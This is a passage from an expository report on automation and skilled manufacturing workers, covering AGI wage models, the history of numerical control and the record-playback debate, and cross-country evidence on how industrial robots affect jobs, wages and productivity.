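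Restrepo also proves that workers' total pay would be at least as high as before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. Much of the disagreement arises because Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that uses no computing power for work. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise far above their no-automation level, then fall back to it when automation is complete. Restrepo's result therefore doesn't rule out a fall below today's pay, which already reflects decades of working with machines. It also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed supply of another resource, such as minerals, can make wages fall further.

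The speed of the change depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually if AI can already do the work but computing power is scarce. If computing power is plentiful but the algorithms aren't good enough yet, a breakthrough can cut the pay for a skill almost immediately. Programming machine tools is closer to the second case because a shop can install new software in a day, whereas clamping and fitting metal is closer to the first because someone has to build and install each robot.

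Both models rely on strong assumptions about physical work. Restrepo assumes that computers will be able to control machines well enough to do any physical task at some finite cost. Korinek and Suh's basic model covers only mental tasks, and an extension adds physical ones. Neither model predicts when a robot could fit a distorted hull plate for less than a shipyard worker costs.

In the models, people's living standards depend on what they own as well as what they are paid. Total output keeps growing in Restrepo's model, but most of the income goes to the owners of computing power. A welder who owned enough of it could become richer while her wages fell. For people who own none, Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it.

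## Numerical control and the machinists

Economic models do not settle whether skilled workers gain or lose when machines take over the core of their job. This has already happened to machinists. Their main work was guiding a cutting tool by hand until numerical control began to take it over in the 1950s, first in aircraft factories.

### From handwheels to tape

On a conventional milling machine, the machinist turns handwheels to move the metal and the cutter, and judges the cut by sight, sound and feel. Cutting a straight slot takes one wheel, but cutting a curve requires turning two at once at speeds that keep changing. By the 1940s, tracer machines could cut curves by following a template, but someone had to make a template for each surface.

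Numerical control moves a machine tool with motors instead of handwheels and guides it with numbers instead of a template. A programmer describes the part mathematically, works out the cutter's path and breaks it into short, straight moves. Early machines read these moves from a tape, while sensors tracked the cutter's position so the controller could correct errors.

On an arc of radius R, a straight move of length s strays from the true curve by at most about

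s² ÷ (8R)

If R is 500 mm, moves of 10 mm keep the error to 0.025 mm, or about a thousandth of an inch. A one-metre cut then takes 100 moves, and a wing panel with 200 such cuts takes 20,000. Graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote the first programs by hand, which was so slow that the engineers soon started using a computer.

The idea for numerical control came from John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan. To make a curved template, his company calculated points along the curve, drilled a hole at each one and filed away the metal in between. Parsons realised that the computer doing the calculations could also position the drill. According to Noble's *Social choice in machine design* (1979), he persuaded the US Air Force to fund the idea in 1949. MIT did most of the research and demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in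 1952.

The Air Force paid for numerical control because faster aircraft needed parts that were difficult and expensive to machine, such as wing skins of varying thickness. It also wanted to be able to move production quickly between factories in wartime. Private companies were much less interested, and by 1953 only one machine-tool builder had put its own money into the technology. In 1955, the Air Force committed to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of the machines in its suppliers' factories. It spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959. Many aircraft companies had cost-plus contracts, under which the government covered their costs and added a profit, so they had little reason to demand cheaper machines.

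The Air Force also pushed the industry to adopt a single programming language, APT, which could direct a cutter along five axes at once. APT required a large computer and a highly trained programmer. Noble argues that making it the standard held back for a decade simpler languages that would have suited small shops.

### The argument over record-playback

In 1946 and 1947, General Electric (GE) and the machine-tool builder Gisholt had developed another way to put a machinist's skill on tape, called record-playback. A machinist made the first part while the machine recorded its own movements, and the machine then repeated them to make the rest. The shop needed neither a programmer nor a computer, and Noble says the method was as accurate as numerical control, to within a thousandth of an inch.

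Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that manufacturers rejected record-playback partly because it left machinists in charge. Machinists could limit their pace because managers couldn't make the parts without them. If someone in an office wrote the program, managers could set the pace. An engineer who had worked on both systems at GE told Noble that numerical control put the process "firmly in the hands of management". GE had started its automation project soon after machinists led the biggest strike in the company's history.

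A British study from 1968 supports part of this argument. Machinists kept both their old pay scale and their control of the whole process only where shops used record-playback or another simple control that the machinists could set themselves. But the study found only six record-playback machines.

The main reply to Noble is technical, and he concedes much of it. The Air Force wanted parts that required the machine to move along four or five axes. Machinists couldn't make these parts by hand, so they couldn't record the movements for playback. A program is also easier to revise than a recording. If an engineer moves a hole, the programmer can change a few numbers, whereas a machinist might have to make and record the part again.

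B. Kuttner, the president of a tool and die company, also replied, in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books. He argued that small shops used numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that he had never seen it work without an experienced machinist in control. He accepted that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting, but said those companies owned fewer than 10 percent of the machines. The journalist James Fallows replied that, according to a 1983 survey, plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of the machines, so Kuttner's experience was less typical than he thought.

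Noble's evidence about motives comes largely from interviews conducted decades after the decisions. His explanation is weak for complex wing parts. It is stronger for simple parts, which record-playback could have handled, but even for those, Air Force money gave manufacturers a separate reason to choose numerical control.

Noble has better evidence that the technology didn't determine who wrote the programs. At its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, GE didn't let operators edit programs on its new computer-controlled machines. A state-owned factory in Kongsberg, Norway, used the same types of machine to make similar products, and its operators routinely rewrote the programs. The factory had trained them all in programming, and their union had a right to take part in decisions about new technology. Noble acknowledges that Kongsberg was unusual even for Norway. Specialists there still wrote most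 of the programs for highly complex aircraft parts. Because Lynn's operators weren't allowed to edit programs, a machine was likely to stand idle until morning if its program failed on a late shift, when no programmer was there.

Managers elsewhere also got less control than they had hoped. Cutters wear, castings vary, and metal springs back when a clamp releases it, so operators had to keep adjusting the machines. In many shops, operators used a dial to hold the cutting speed at 70 or 80 percent of what the program specified. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 percent. Companies that put unskilled people on the machines soon found they needed experienced operators, partly because a collision could wreck expensive equipment.

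### Three decades of slow change

Numerical control spread slowly. In 1976–78, a quarter of a century after MIT's demonstration, only about 3 percent of metal-cutting machine tools in the metalworking industry had it (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1982). A survey of more than 350 companies found that it reduced machining time by 35 to 50 percent, and one person could often run two machines. But most metalworking firms were small, and their orders were too unpredictable to justify the cost.

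As electronics became cheaper, the computer's share of the cost of a computer-controlled machine tool fell from half in the late 1960s to less than a fifth by the early 1980s. Japanese manufacturers also designed cheaper, less precise machines for ordinary factories. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) report in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* that the computer-controlled share of Japan's lathe exports rose from 25 percent in 1975 to 95 percent in 1985.

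The number of American machinists grew during the 1970s, as Rosenthal (1982), in *Shortages of machinists*, shows with figures from a household survey.

| Occupation (United States) | Jobs in 1972 | Jobs in 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinists | 377,000 | 567,000 |
| Tool and die makers | 184,000 | 176,000 |
| Job and die setters | 94,000 | 91,000 |
| Less skilled machine operatives | 625,000 | 502,000 |

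The figures are poor evidence that numerical control replaced operatives and created work for machinists. More than half of the fall in operatives occurred in a single year, in a miscellaneous category called "other precision machines", which suggests that the survey changed how it classified people. Rosenthal also thinks that many operators of numerically controlled machines described themselves as machinists. A survey of employers counted only 304,000 machinists in 1980.

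Employers complained throughout the 1970s that they couldn't find enough machinists. If the shortage was severe, machinists' pay should have risen faster than other factory workers' pay. In Chicago, machinists earned 31 percent more than the average production worker in 1972 and 32 percent more in 1980. In Boston, the difference shrank from 47 to 22 percent. Employers also trained fewer machinists through formal apprenticeships, with the number completing one each year falling from 3,822 in 1970 to 2,450 in 1979, although these figures leave out the shorter programmes that some firms ran.

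### Measuring the effect on jobs

Boustan and her colleagues estimate how the spread of computer numerical control (CNC) affected employment. They compare industries by the types of tool each owned in 1958, before the technology spread. Some types were easier to computerise than others, so an industry that relied on lathes was likely to change sooner than one that relied on grinders. Comparing industries by how many CNC machines they bought could mislead, because a growing industry buys more of every kind of machine.

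For each industry, they calculate

CNC exposure = sum over tool types of (share of the industry's tools in 1958 × computerised share of that tool's exports so far)

Suppose 80 percent of lathes and 20 percent of grinders sold so far are computerised. An industry whose tools were 60 percent lathes and 40 percent grinders would have an exposure of 56 percent. If the proportions were reversed, its exposure would be 44 percent. This measure is based on an industry's machines, unlike a job's exposure, which is based on its tasks.

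The measure uses exports from Japan, Germany and Italy, so it depends less on what American factories wanted to buy. American demand could still affect it because the United States bought about 40 percent of Japan's exports, though the researchers argue that Japanese firms designed mainly for customers at home. The measure tracks actual purchases fairly well. Aircraft makers were among the most exposed, at 38 percent by 1990, and car makers were still slightly below that level in 2000.

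The table shows the estimated effect of 10 percentage points more exposure, roughly the gap between the aircraft and car industries in 1990. The study covers seven metal industries from 1968 to 2007, with a shorter period for union membership. The figures by education are for men only.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Value added per worker | +9% | Yes |
| Production jobs | −11% | Yes |
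| All jobs | −6% | No |
| Men who didn't finish high school | −21% | Yes |
| Men with only a high school diploma | −14% | Yes |
| Men with some college | −8% | No |
| Men with a college degree | +18% | Borderline |
| Non-union jobs | −15% | Yes |
| Union jobs | 0% | No |

The loss of production jobs is the firmest employment result, since it holds in every variation the researchers tried. The effect on total employment is much less certain. An early version of the study, *Automation After the Assembly Line*, reported that total employment rose, but later versions dropped that finding. The study covers only seven industries, so removing one can change the estimates a great deal. Leaving out precision mechanisms raises the estimated loss of all jobs from 6 to 19 percent and makes it statistically significant, while the gain for college graduates disappears.

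The estimate of no change in union members' jobs is also uncertain. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 15 percent to a gain of about 18 percent, so union members could have lost nearly as many jobs as everyone else. About 45 percent of metalworkers belonged to a union in the early 1970s, and the researchers suspect that unions bargained for job protection in return for accepting the machines. When General Motors re-equipped a New Jersey plant in the 1980s, for example, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees.

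Some workers went back to school. Among men from these industries without a bachelor's degree, 10 more points of exposure raised college enrolment by 2.5 percentage points. That is a large increase relative to the average of about 5 percent, but it amounts to one extra student for every 40 men. Full-time study for four-year degrees accounted for about half of the increase, and few machinists with a family and a mortgage could afford that.

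The researchers also compared 722 local labour markets between 1970 and 2000. Seattle and Detroit both depended on heavy manufacturing, but Seattle made aircraft and so was more exposed. An extra 3 points of local exposure reduced the share of the population working in metal manufacturing by 3.2 percentage points, a large effect given that this share averaged only about 5 percent in 1970. Yet overall manufacturing employment fell by only 0.35 points, and total employment hardly changed. Other factories hired more people, and shops and wholesalers hired more men.

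The study measures outcomes for places and doesn't track what displaced workers earned afterwards. A displaced machinist may have found an equally good job at a plastics factory, or she may have earned much less in a shop while the factory hired someone younger.

### Set-up times and skill

Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2007), in *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?*, compared factories that make valves. Those that adopted new computer-based equipment reduced the time spent on set-up, cutting and inspection, and began to make more customised valves.

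Faster set-up explains much of the shift to custom work. If setting up takes S minutes, cutting takes r minutes per part and the batch contains Q parts, the time per part is

S ÷ Q + r

Suppose cutting takes 6 minutes and new equipment reduces set-up from three hours to one.

| Batch size | Minutes per part before | Minutes per part after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| 100 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 15% |

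Small batches benefit far more than large ones, so a plant with the new machines has a reason to seek customers who want ten unusual valves instead of a hundred ordinary ones.

Bartel and colleagues found that the plants also began to require more skill from machine operators, particularly technical and problem-solving skills. This would make sense if operators changed products more often. But the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, visited factories and found that running a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than running a conventional one, while maintenance had become more challenging. *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills* (Keefe, 1991) examined 57 machining jobs over 30 years and found that average skill had fallen by 1 percent or not at all, depending on the measure.

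These findings can all be true, because the skill a job requires depends on which tasks the machine leaves to people. Keefe's average could stay the same while some machinists moved into better jobs and others into worse ones. That average is still evidence against any claim that numerical control deskilled the whole trade.

### Who did the programming?

Programming was the main new task, and machinists did much of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 1982 that a growing number of firms were retraining skilled machinists as programmers. In shops that make small batches, the same person often programs, sets up and runs the machine. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Human Touch* cites an estimate that machinists write the programs at the machine in 60 percent of shops with CNC.

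Programming created few separate jobs, however. Speaking of Precision, a trade blog, cites official figures from around 2010 showing 16,600 CNC programmers nationwide. Most of the new work became part of the machinist's job, so it helped people already in the trade more than those who had been forced out of it.

Machinist jobs have lasted better than toolmaking jobs. The 1980 survey of employers counted about 282,000 machinists (workers who mark out metal for cutting were listed separately) and 163,000 tool and die makers. In 2025 there were 288,300 machinists but only 56,700 tool and die makers. Numerical control probably contributed to the toolmakers' decline, because it reduced the need for the templates and jigs they made. The comparison can't show how much of the fall was due to numerical control, though, because the categories have changed since 1980 and imports also took work from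 American toolmakers.

### How far the precedent applies

Like early numerical control, general-purpose robots can switch between small batches and started out too expensive for most private buyers. The Navy's support for Hadrian's automated factory resembles the Air Force's purchases in the 1950s, which kept numerical control going until cheap electronics made it attractive to ordinary shops. If robots follow the same course, they could remain rare for years and then spread quickly once they become cheap enough.

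General-purpose robots could also spread faster than numerical control did. A shop had to replace or rebuild a machine tool to get numerical control, but it can put a robot in front of a machine it already owns. New software can then improve the robot without another large purchase.

Robots that learn from workers' demonstrations are closer to record-playback than to numerical control. But each record-playback tape worked for only one kind of part, so a shop that made small batches needed the machinist again for the next order. A robot foundation model can use a worker's demonstrations to handle parts she has never seen, and the company can copy the model to other factories. Workers who teach robots may therefore have less bargaining power than record-playback would have given machinists.

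Machinists might also find it harder to move to other work. CNC stayed mostly within metalworking for decades because wood and plastic were harder to machine automatically, and factories that used those materials kept hiring. General-purpose robots can work with many materials. Within the trade, numerical control left machinists to clamp the metal, load the machine and write or correct the programs. Robots are now taking over some of the loading, and AI already drafts many of the programs. Vault, a careers site, cites an official projection that the number of CNC programmers will grow by 15 percent between 2023 and 2033, but growth could easily be slower if AI improves.

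General-purpose robots may also raise productivity less than numerical control did, at least at first. Numerical control cut machining time by a third or more and let factories make parts that nobody could make by hand. Many general-purpose robots still work more slowly than people, so they may displace workers without saving factories much.

Employers will again have some choice about who corrects and retrains the robots. A factory can train its machinists to do it, much as Kongsberg let its operators rewrite programs, or it can reserve that work for engineers, as GE did at Lynn.

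## Industrial robots since 1990: jobs, wages and productivity

Industrial robots mostly took over work other than metal cutting, which numerical control had changed. The United States had about 0.4 industrial robots per 1,000 workers in the early 1990s and about 1.4 by the late 2000s. Car factories had the largest share.

Firms that buy robots usually hire more people, but American areas whose industries bought robots lost jobs. Both findings can be true, because a firm that buys robots may take customers from its rivals, which then cut jobs.

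Most studies of industries and regions use robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that surveys robot suppliers every year. The counts show how many robots each industry in a country has, but not which towns or factories have them. Researchers have to estimate where the robots are, and much of the debate is about their methods.

### Industries in 17 countries

In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which over 14 years would make productivity about 5 percent higher than without them. They also found that robots lowered prices, and they found no significant fall in total employment.

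To avoid crediting robots with growth that had other causes, Graetz and Michaels looked at how many of each industry's tasks suited robots. Industries with many such tasks had more reason to adopt robots, whether or not the industries were growing.

Some workers lost out even though the total held steady. The World Economic Forum's *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015), an early summary of the findings, reports that robots raised wages overall but reduced low-skilled workers' hours and their share of the wage bill. Middle-skilled workers had smaller losses, and high-skilled workers saw no significant change. These groups are broad, and a machinist with an apprenticeship would probably count as middle-skilled.

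A finding of "no significant fall" in employment means that the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero, so robots may still have eliminated some jobs. Comparing industries can also miss some losses. If a car plant lays off welders and they stop eating out, the lost restaurant jobs appear in an industry with no robots.

### American local labour markets

Comparing places can capture those losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They estimated each area's exposure to robots with the same kind of weighted sum that Boustan and her colleagues used for computerised machine tools:

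exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots it added per 1,000 workers)

Acemoglu and Restrepo also subtract the robots an industry would have needed just to keep up with its own growth.

Between 1990 and 2007, each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of an area's population with a private-sector job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with areas that had no exposure to robots. This estimate is equivalent to about six jobs lost per robot.

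Manufacturing accounted for only about a third of the fall in employment, or roughly two of the six jobs lost per robot. The other losses were in businesses such as builders, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend.

The national effect is smaller than the local one, because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and from the profits robots generate. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the national employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42 percent. By their estimate, robots had eliminated about 400,000 jobs by 2007, or 3.3 per robot. The local effect of rising imports from China was about two and a half times that of robots.

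The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model of trade between areas. The researchers assume, for example, that a robot cuts the cost of a task by 30 percent and does the work of three people. Reasonable changes to these assumptions made little difference, but the researchers still advise more caution about the national results.

The job losses were concentrated in blue-collar occupations, including machinists, welders, assemblers and people who move materials. Men lost more jobs than women, whose losses were mostly outside manufacturing. Even people with master's degrees or doctorates didn't gain. About three-quarters of the extra people without jobs had stopped looking for work, so the unemployment rate wouldn't include them.

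When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the local employment effect shrank to 0.25 percentage points but the wage effect grew to 1.1 percent. They suggest that employers hired some people back as wages kept falling in the affected areas, in which case a region could recover its jobs and still be poorer.

The estimates are hard to apply to later robots. In 2015, the Boston Consulting Group published two scenarios for 2025, with the world's stock of robots nearly tripling in one and quadrupling in the other. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that these would lower the American employment rate by 0.6 and 1 percentage points respectively. The stock grew from about 1.5 million to 5 million, which is between the two scenarios, but much of the growth was in China, so the effect on American employment was probably smaller than they calculated. Multiplying the number of humanoids by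 3.3 jobs would be even less accurate, because that estimate comes from machines that do the work of about three people, while a humanoid such as UBTech's Walker S2 does at most half the work of one.

### Robots abroad as an instrument

A car maker might buy robots because its union has won a pay rise, or delay buying them because of a local recession. Either event would also affect employment, so a simple comparison of places with more and fewer robots would not separate the effect of robots from the effects of these events.

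Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore looked at the robots that the same industries had added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. A better welding robot can lead factories in both Sweden and the United States to buy robots, while a pay dispute in Detroit doesn't affect what Swedish factories buy. The researchers combined the European figures with each American area's mix of industries in 1970, before robots mattered much, and used only the part of American adoption that this combination predicted. Such a predictor, which economists call an instrument, is useful only if it affects local jobs through robots alone.

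That condition may not hold. Cheap imports or some other technology might have hurt the car industry in every rich country at once and led factories to buy robots in response. European adoption would then reflect the same trouble that was putting Americans out of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for imports from China and found similar effects when they accounted for Mexican imports, offshoring and investment in computers. They also found that the areas most exposed to robots after 1990 hadn't been doing worse than others in the two decades before. This makes a long-running decline an unlikely explanation, but doesn't rule out a new problem that began in the 1990s.

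The method also depends on one industry. The car industry's share of local jobs explains 67 percent of the variation in exposure between areas, so the study is partly a comparison of car towns with everywhere else. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that other shocks to car towns could affect their results. When they separated exposure to robots in the car industry from exposure in other industries, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the employment rate by 0.46 percentage points in the car industry and 0.37 in the others. The second estimate is less precise, with a range of about 0.14 to 0.60, but it is the best evidence that the result isn't only about cars.

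Critics have also questioned how precise such estimates are. Areas with similar industries tend to have good and bad years together, so 722 areas provide less information than 722 independent cases would, and ordinary calculations can understate the margin of error. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that correcting for this made no systematic difference to their results, but the correction matters more for estimates from Germany.

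### Germany

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied nearly the same method to data from 402 German areas for 1994 to 2014. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. The researchers estimate that each robot eliminated 1.7 factory jobs but other employers in the area added about 2.0, leaving total employment roughly unchanged.

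With the stricter margin of error, the effect on factories ranges from a loss of nearly 4 jobs per robot to a small gain. The gain in services is just as uncertain. The effect on total employment ranges from a loss of about 2 jobs per robot to a gain of about 2.5, which still rules out a local loss as large as the American one.

Germany and the United States may not differ much in factory jobs lost per robot. Dauth and colleagues describe the German loss as about half the American one, but the rough calculation of two American factory jobs lost per robot puts the two countries closer together. They differ more outside factories, where the United States lost jobs and Germany gained them.

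Nearly all the German job gains were in services for other businesses, such as information technology, cleaning and security. Some of these jobs may not have been new. If a car maker moves its cleaners to a contractor, the figures show fewer factory jobs and more service jobs, even though the same people are doing the same work. Dauth and colleagues think automation may have encouraged such outsourcing. They also note that German factories adopted robots without mass layoffs, which probably protected local shops and restaurants.

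German employers reduced their factory workforce mostly by hiring fewer people. The table breaks down the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers by what each group was doing in 1994.

| Situation in 1994 | Effect on factory employment in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Working at the same plant as in 2014 | +0.17% |
| Working at a different plant | −0.25% |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25% |
| Working outside manufacturing | −0.05% |
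| Working in another region | 0.00% |
| Not employed | −0.09% |
| Total | −0.47% |

Existing factory workers became more likely to stay at the same plant, often in a different occupation, but those who left had more trouble finding work at another plant. Young people who would otherwise have started in a factory account for just over half of the total decline, and many of them started in services instead.

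Young workers also trained for different work. In an area with average exposure, robots raised the share of young workers with a university degree by about half a percentage point and lowered the share with an apprenticeship by about 0.4 points. Dauth and colleagues think young people could have ended up better off, but the shift leaves fewer trained people to replace the machinists and toolmakers who retire.

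Unions may have influenced which workers lost out from robots. In areas with stronger unions, robots had about twice as large an effect on workers' chances of staying at their plant as elsewhere, and factory employment fell by about a third as much. But the difference in total job losses is too imprecise to be strong evidence, and strongly unionised areas may differ in other ways.

Müller, who studied German plants before and after they adopted robots, found no fall in employment for any occupation or age group, but a sharp rise in turnover among low-skilled workers. The new tasks benefited young workers most. That result is compatible with the finding that young people bore most of the adjustment, because a plant that adopts robots can be a good place for a young worker while the industry around it offers fewer jobs.

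### Firms that buy robots

Researchers who study individual firms can identify which ones use robots. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) draws on 27 years of surveys of Spanish manufacturers. Within four years of adopting robots, firms produced 20 to 25 percent more and employed about 10 percent more people than similar firms without them. Labour costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points as a share of output. The researchers found no job losses at these firms for any type of worker, including the low-skilled.

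*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) examined more than 55,000 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but they employed a fifth of all manufacturing workers. Compared with other firms, their total hours worked rose by 10.9 percent, value added per hour by about 9.5 percent, and hourly pay by less than 1 percent. When the researchers gave larger firms more weight, the gain in hours halved and the pay rise disappeared.

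*Robots and Work* compares US plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 with similar plants nearby. Employment rose 15 percent at the plants that adopted robots, and they looked for more design, maintenance and other technical skills in people who would work with the robots.

Danish firms' sales rose by 20 percent around the time they adopted robots, while their wage bills rose by 8 percent, according to Heckman (2023), a set of lecture slides on research by the economist Anders Humlum. Labour costs therefore fell by about 10 percent relative to sales. Humlum found that the firms laid off production workers and hired engineers and other technical staff. In Spain, by contrast, no group of workers lost jobs at the adopting firms.

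Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri studied Finnish manufacturers that won government subsidies for new technology, including computer-controlled machine tools as well as robots. The firms hired more people and kept much the same mix of skills. They mostly used the technology to make new products, so they had less reason to replace the workers who made the old ones.

These results are encouraging for workers at these firms, but they don't prove that robots caused all of the growth. In Spain, firms that adopted robots were already larger and more productive than others. Acemoglu et al. (2025) note that adopters often follow different trends from other firms even before the robots arrive. For example, a firm that has just won a big order may buy a robot and hire welders to fill it.

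Statistical corrections can remove some of this bias, but in France, attempts to separate the effect of automation from firms' own growth have given opposite results. Researchers found that jobs fell when they measured automation by robot imports, but rose when they measured it by investment in all industrial equipment, which includes many machines that don't replace anyone.

### How adopters grow while their industry shrinks

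Even a perfect estimate of robots' effects on the firms that adopt them wouldn't show their effects on the whole industry. Suppose five firms each employ 200 people and sell 200 machines a year. One buys robots, which reduce the labor it needs to 0.8 workers per machine. It cuts its price and sells 275 machines a year. Some of its new customers wouldn't have bought at the old price, but most would have bought from a rival.

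| | Machines sold before | Workers before | Machines sold after | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with robots | 200 | 200 | 275 | 220 |
| Four rivals together | 800 | 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Industry | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,035 | 980 |

The firm with robots employs 10 percent more people, but the industry employs 2 percent fewer. For the industry to keep all 1,000 jobs, total sales would have had to rise to 1,055 machines.

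Comparing the firm with its rivals would be even more misleading, because part of the difference in employment comes from the harm the robots did to the rivals. The firm's employment rose by 10 percent while theirs fell by 5 percent, so the robots would seem to have increased employment by 15 percent.

Something similar happened in France, where a firm's employment fell by 2.5 percent when its competitors' use of robots rose by 10 percentage points. Acemoglu and colleagues combined the gains at adopters with the losses from competition and estimated that robots reduced employment in the average industry by 3.2 percent. In an industry with 1,000 workers, adopters would add 7 jobs and competition would eliminate 39. The calculation leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

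In Spain, firms without robots lost about 10 percent of their jobs when firms with robots accounted for half of their industry's sales. If each group employed half the workers, the 10 percent gain at firms with robots would roughly offset this loss. *Robots and Work* found a similar balance in the United States, with a negligible effect on total industry employment. Firm-level results look so favourable because firms with robots take customers from rivals, but the whole industry doesn't always lose jobs as a result.

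Large firms are in the best position to gain from robots. Mileni Munari explains that automation is more profitable for productive firms because they can spread its fixed cost over more output. In France, 13 percent of firms in the top 1 percent of their industry by sales adopted robots, compared with almost none in the bottom fifth. A machinist at a small supplier could therefore lose her job because another company adopted robots.

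### Machinists, operators and engineers

None of these studies fully covers skilled production workers, because most group workers by education or broad occupation. The best evidence on individuals comes from Dauth and colleagues, who followed about 720,000 German factory workers for 20 years from 1994. All were aged 22 to 44 at the start and had been in their jobs for at least two years.

The researchers compared workers in industries that added many robots (the 75th percentile) with workers in industries that added few (the 25th). Over the 20 years, the more exposed workers spent 171 more days with their original employer. Their total earnings were lower by about 9 percent of one year's pay, but this difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

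Dauth and colleagues argue that workers who stayed at their plants gained from longer employment and better jobs. The evidence for longer employment is stronger. The more exposed workers earned an extra 43 percent of a year's pay from their original employer, but they were also employed there for 171 more days, or 47 percent of a year, so the extra days account for the whole gain. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the study by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, even concluded that workers had accepted lower wages in return for greater job security. It also found that robots raised productivity but not average wages.

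The effects varied more by occupation than by education. Machine operators in the more exposed industries lost about 41 percent of a year's pay, or about 2 percent of their earnings over the two decades. Workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. Engineers, scientists and managers gained slightly, though the gains were not statistically significant.

*German Robots* describes the machine operators who lost most as medium-skilled, which in Germany usually means they had completed an apprenticeship. Vocational training evidently didn't protect people whose main task a robot could do. The American results are consistent with this, since machinists and welders were among those who lost jobs.

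Humlum estimates that robots raised average real wages in Denmark by 0.8 percent but lowered those of production workers by 5.4 percent. Production workers include everyone from welders to assemblers, so the second figure mixes skilled trades with simpler jobs. Technical staff, a separate group that firms hired more of, include skilled technicians as well as engineers and researchers. A welder who learns to program and repair welding robots could therefore move into the group that gained.

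Humlum found that older production workers in Denmark bore most of the losses from robots, because younger ones could still move into technical jobs. In Germany, the young did most of the adjusting, but the studies measure different things. Older Danish workers lost lifetime income and prospects, while young Germans lost a likely route into factory work and often found another career.

Results from the Netherlands also suggest that staying in the same job can be risky. Dutch industry had 12 robots per 10,000 workers in 1993 and 209 in 2020. In *The effects of automation on worker wages*, Madon (2025) reports that blue-collar workers whose routine tasks robots could do had lower earnings and were less likely to be employed. In *Automatic Reaction*, Bessen and colleagues studied Dutch firms' spending on all kinds of automation. Dauth and colleagues cite that study's finding that older workers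 in particular were more likely to leave firms that automated.

### Why the countries differ

Trade may partly explain why the United States and Germany had such different results. The contrast between firms and industries doesn't explain it, because both studies compare whole local economies. The gains in German service jobs came from robots in the car industry, and Germany exports many of its cars. A country can grow by taking customers from its rivals, just as a firm can. If Germany did this, some of the jobs its robots supported may have come at the expense of car workers abroad, and not every country could do the same at once.

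Labour institutions are another likely reason. German works councils, which represent a company's employees, can negotiate over how it reorganises work, and firing people in Germany is expensive. Factories there therefore have a reason to move a welder to another job when a robot takes over the welding. An American factory can lay off a welder more easily and save the cost of retraining her, but she may then spend months without pay.

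Research on China shows the same contrast between firms and workers. In surveys, Chinese firms with robots tend to employ more people. Giuntella, Lu and Wang followed Chinese households and found that workers who were more exposed to robots had lower employment and hourly pay, with the largest losses among the less educated. These results are closer to the American findings than to the German ones, even though China, like Germany, is a major exporter, so exports alone can't explain who loses.

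Across countries, the evidence that robots raise productivity is stronger than the evidence about their effect on total employment. There is also fairly strong evidence that robots reduce demand for production workers, but it is less clear how much of the loss is in lower pay, lost jobs or fewer openings for beginners. A dash in the table marks an outcome that the study's main results don't include.

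| Study | Setting | Employment | Wages | Productivity | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graetz and Michaels | Industries in 17 countries, 1993–2007 | No significant change in total | Higher | +0.36 points a year | Low-skilled workers; middle-skilled workers to a lesser extent |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | US local areas, 1990–2007; per extra robot per 1,000 workers | −0.39 points locally; −0.2 nationally | −0.77% locally; −0.42% nationally | Higher in industries with more robots | Machinists, welders, assemblers; workers in local services |
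| Dauth and colleagues | German areas and workers, 1994–2014 | −1.7 factory jobs per robot, offset in services | Little change on average | Higher | Young people entering factory work; machine operators |
| Koch and colleagues | Spanish firms, 1990–2016 | +10% at adopters; losses at rivals | – | Output +20–25% at adopters | Workers at firms without robots |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | French firms, 2010–2015 | Hours +10.9% at adopters; −3.2% across the industry | +0.9% at adopters | Value added per hour +9.5% at adopters | Workers at competing firms |
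| Humlum | Danish firms and workers | Fewer production workers and more technical staff at adopters | +0.8% on average; −5.4% for production workers | Efficiency about +7% at adopters | Older production workers |
| *Robots and Work* | US plants, 2010–2022 | +15% at adopters; negligible across the industry | – | – | Workers at plants without robots |
| Müller | German plants | No fall for any occupation or age group | – | – | Low-skilled workers, through higher turnover |

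## Employment, pay and bargaining in the skilled trades now

Research on industrial robots draws on decades of records, but general-purpose robots have worked in factories for only a few years and in small numbers. American employment figures for 2025 and 2026 show no sign that general-purpose robots have displaced machinists, welders or aircraft assemblers, though the figures probably wouldn't reveal a loss of a few thousand jobs.

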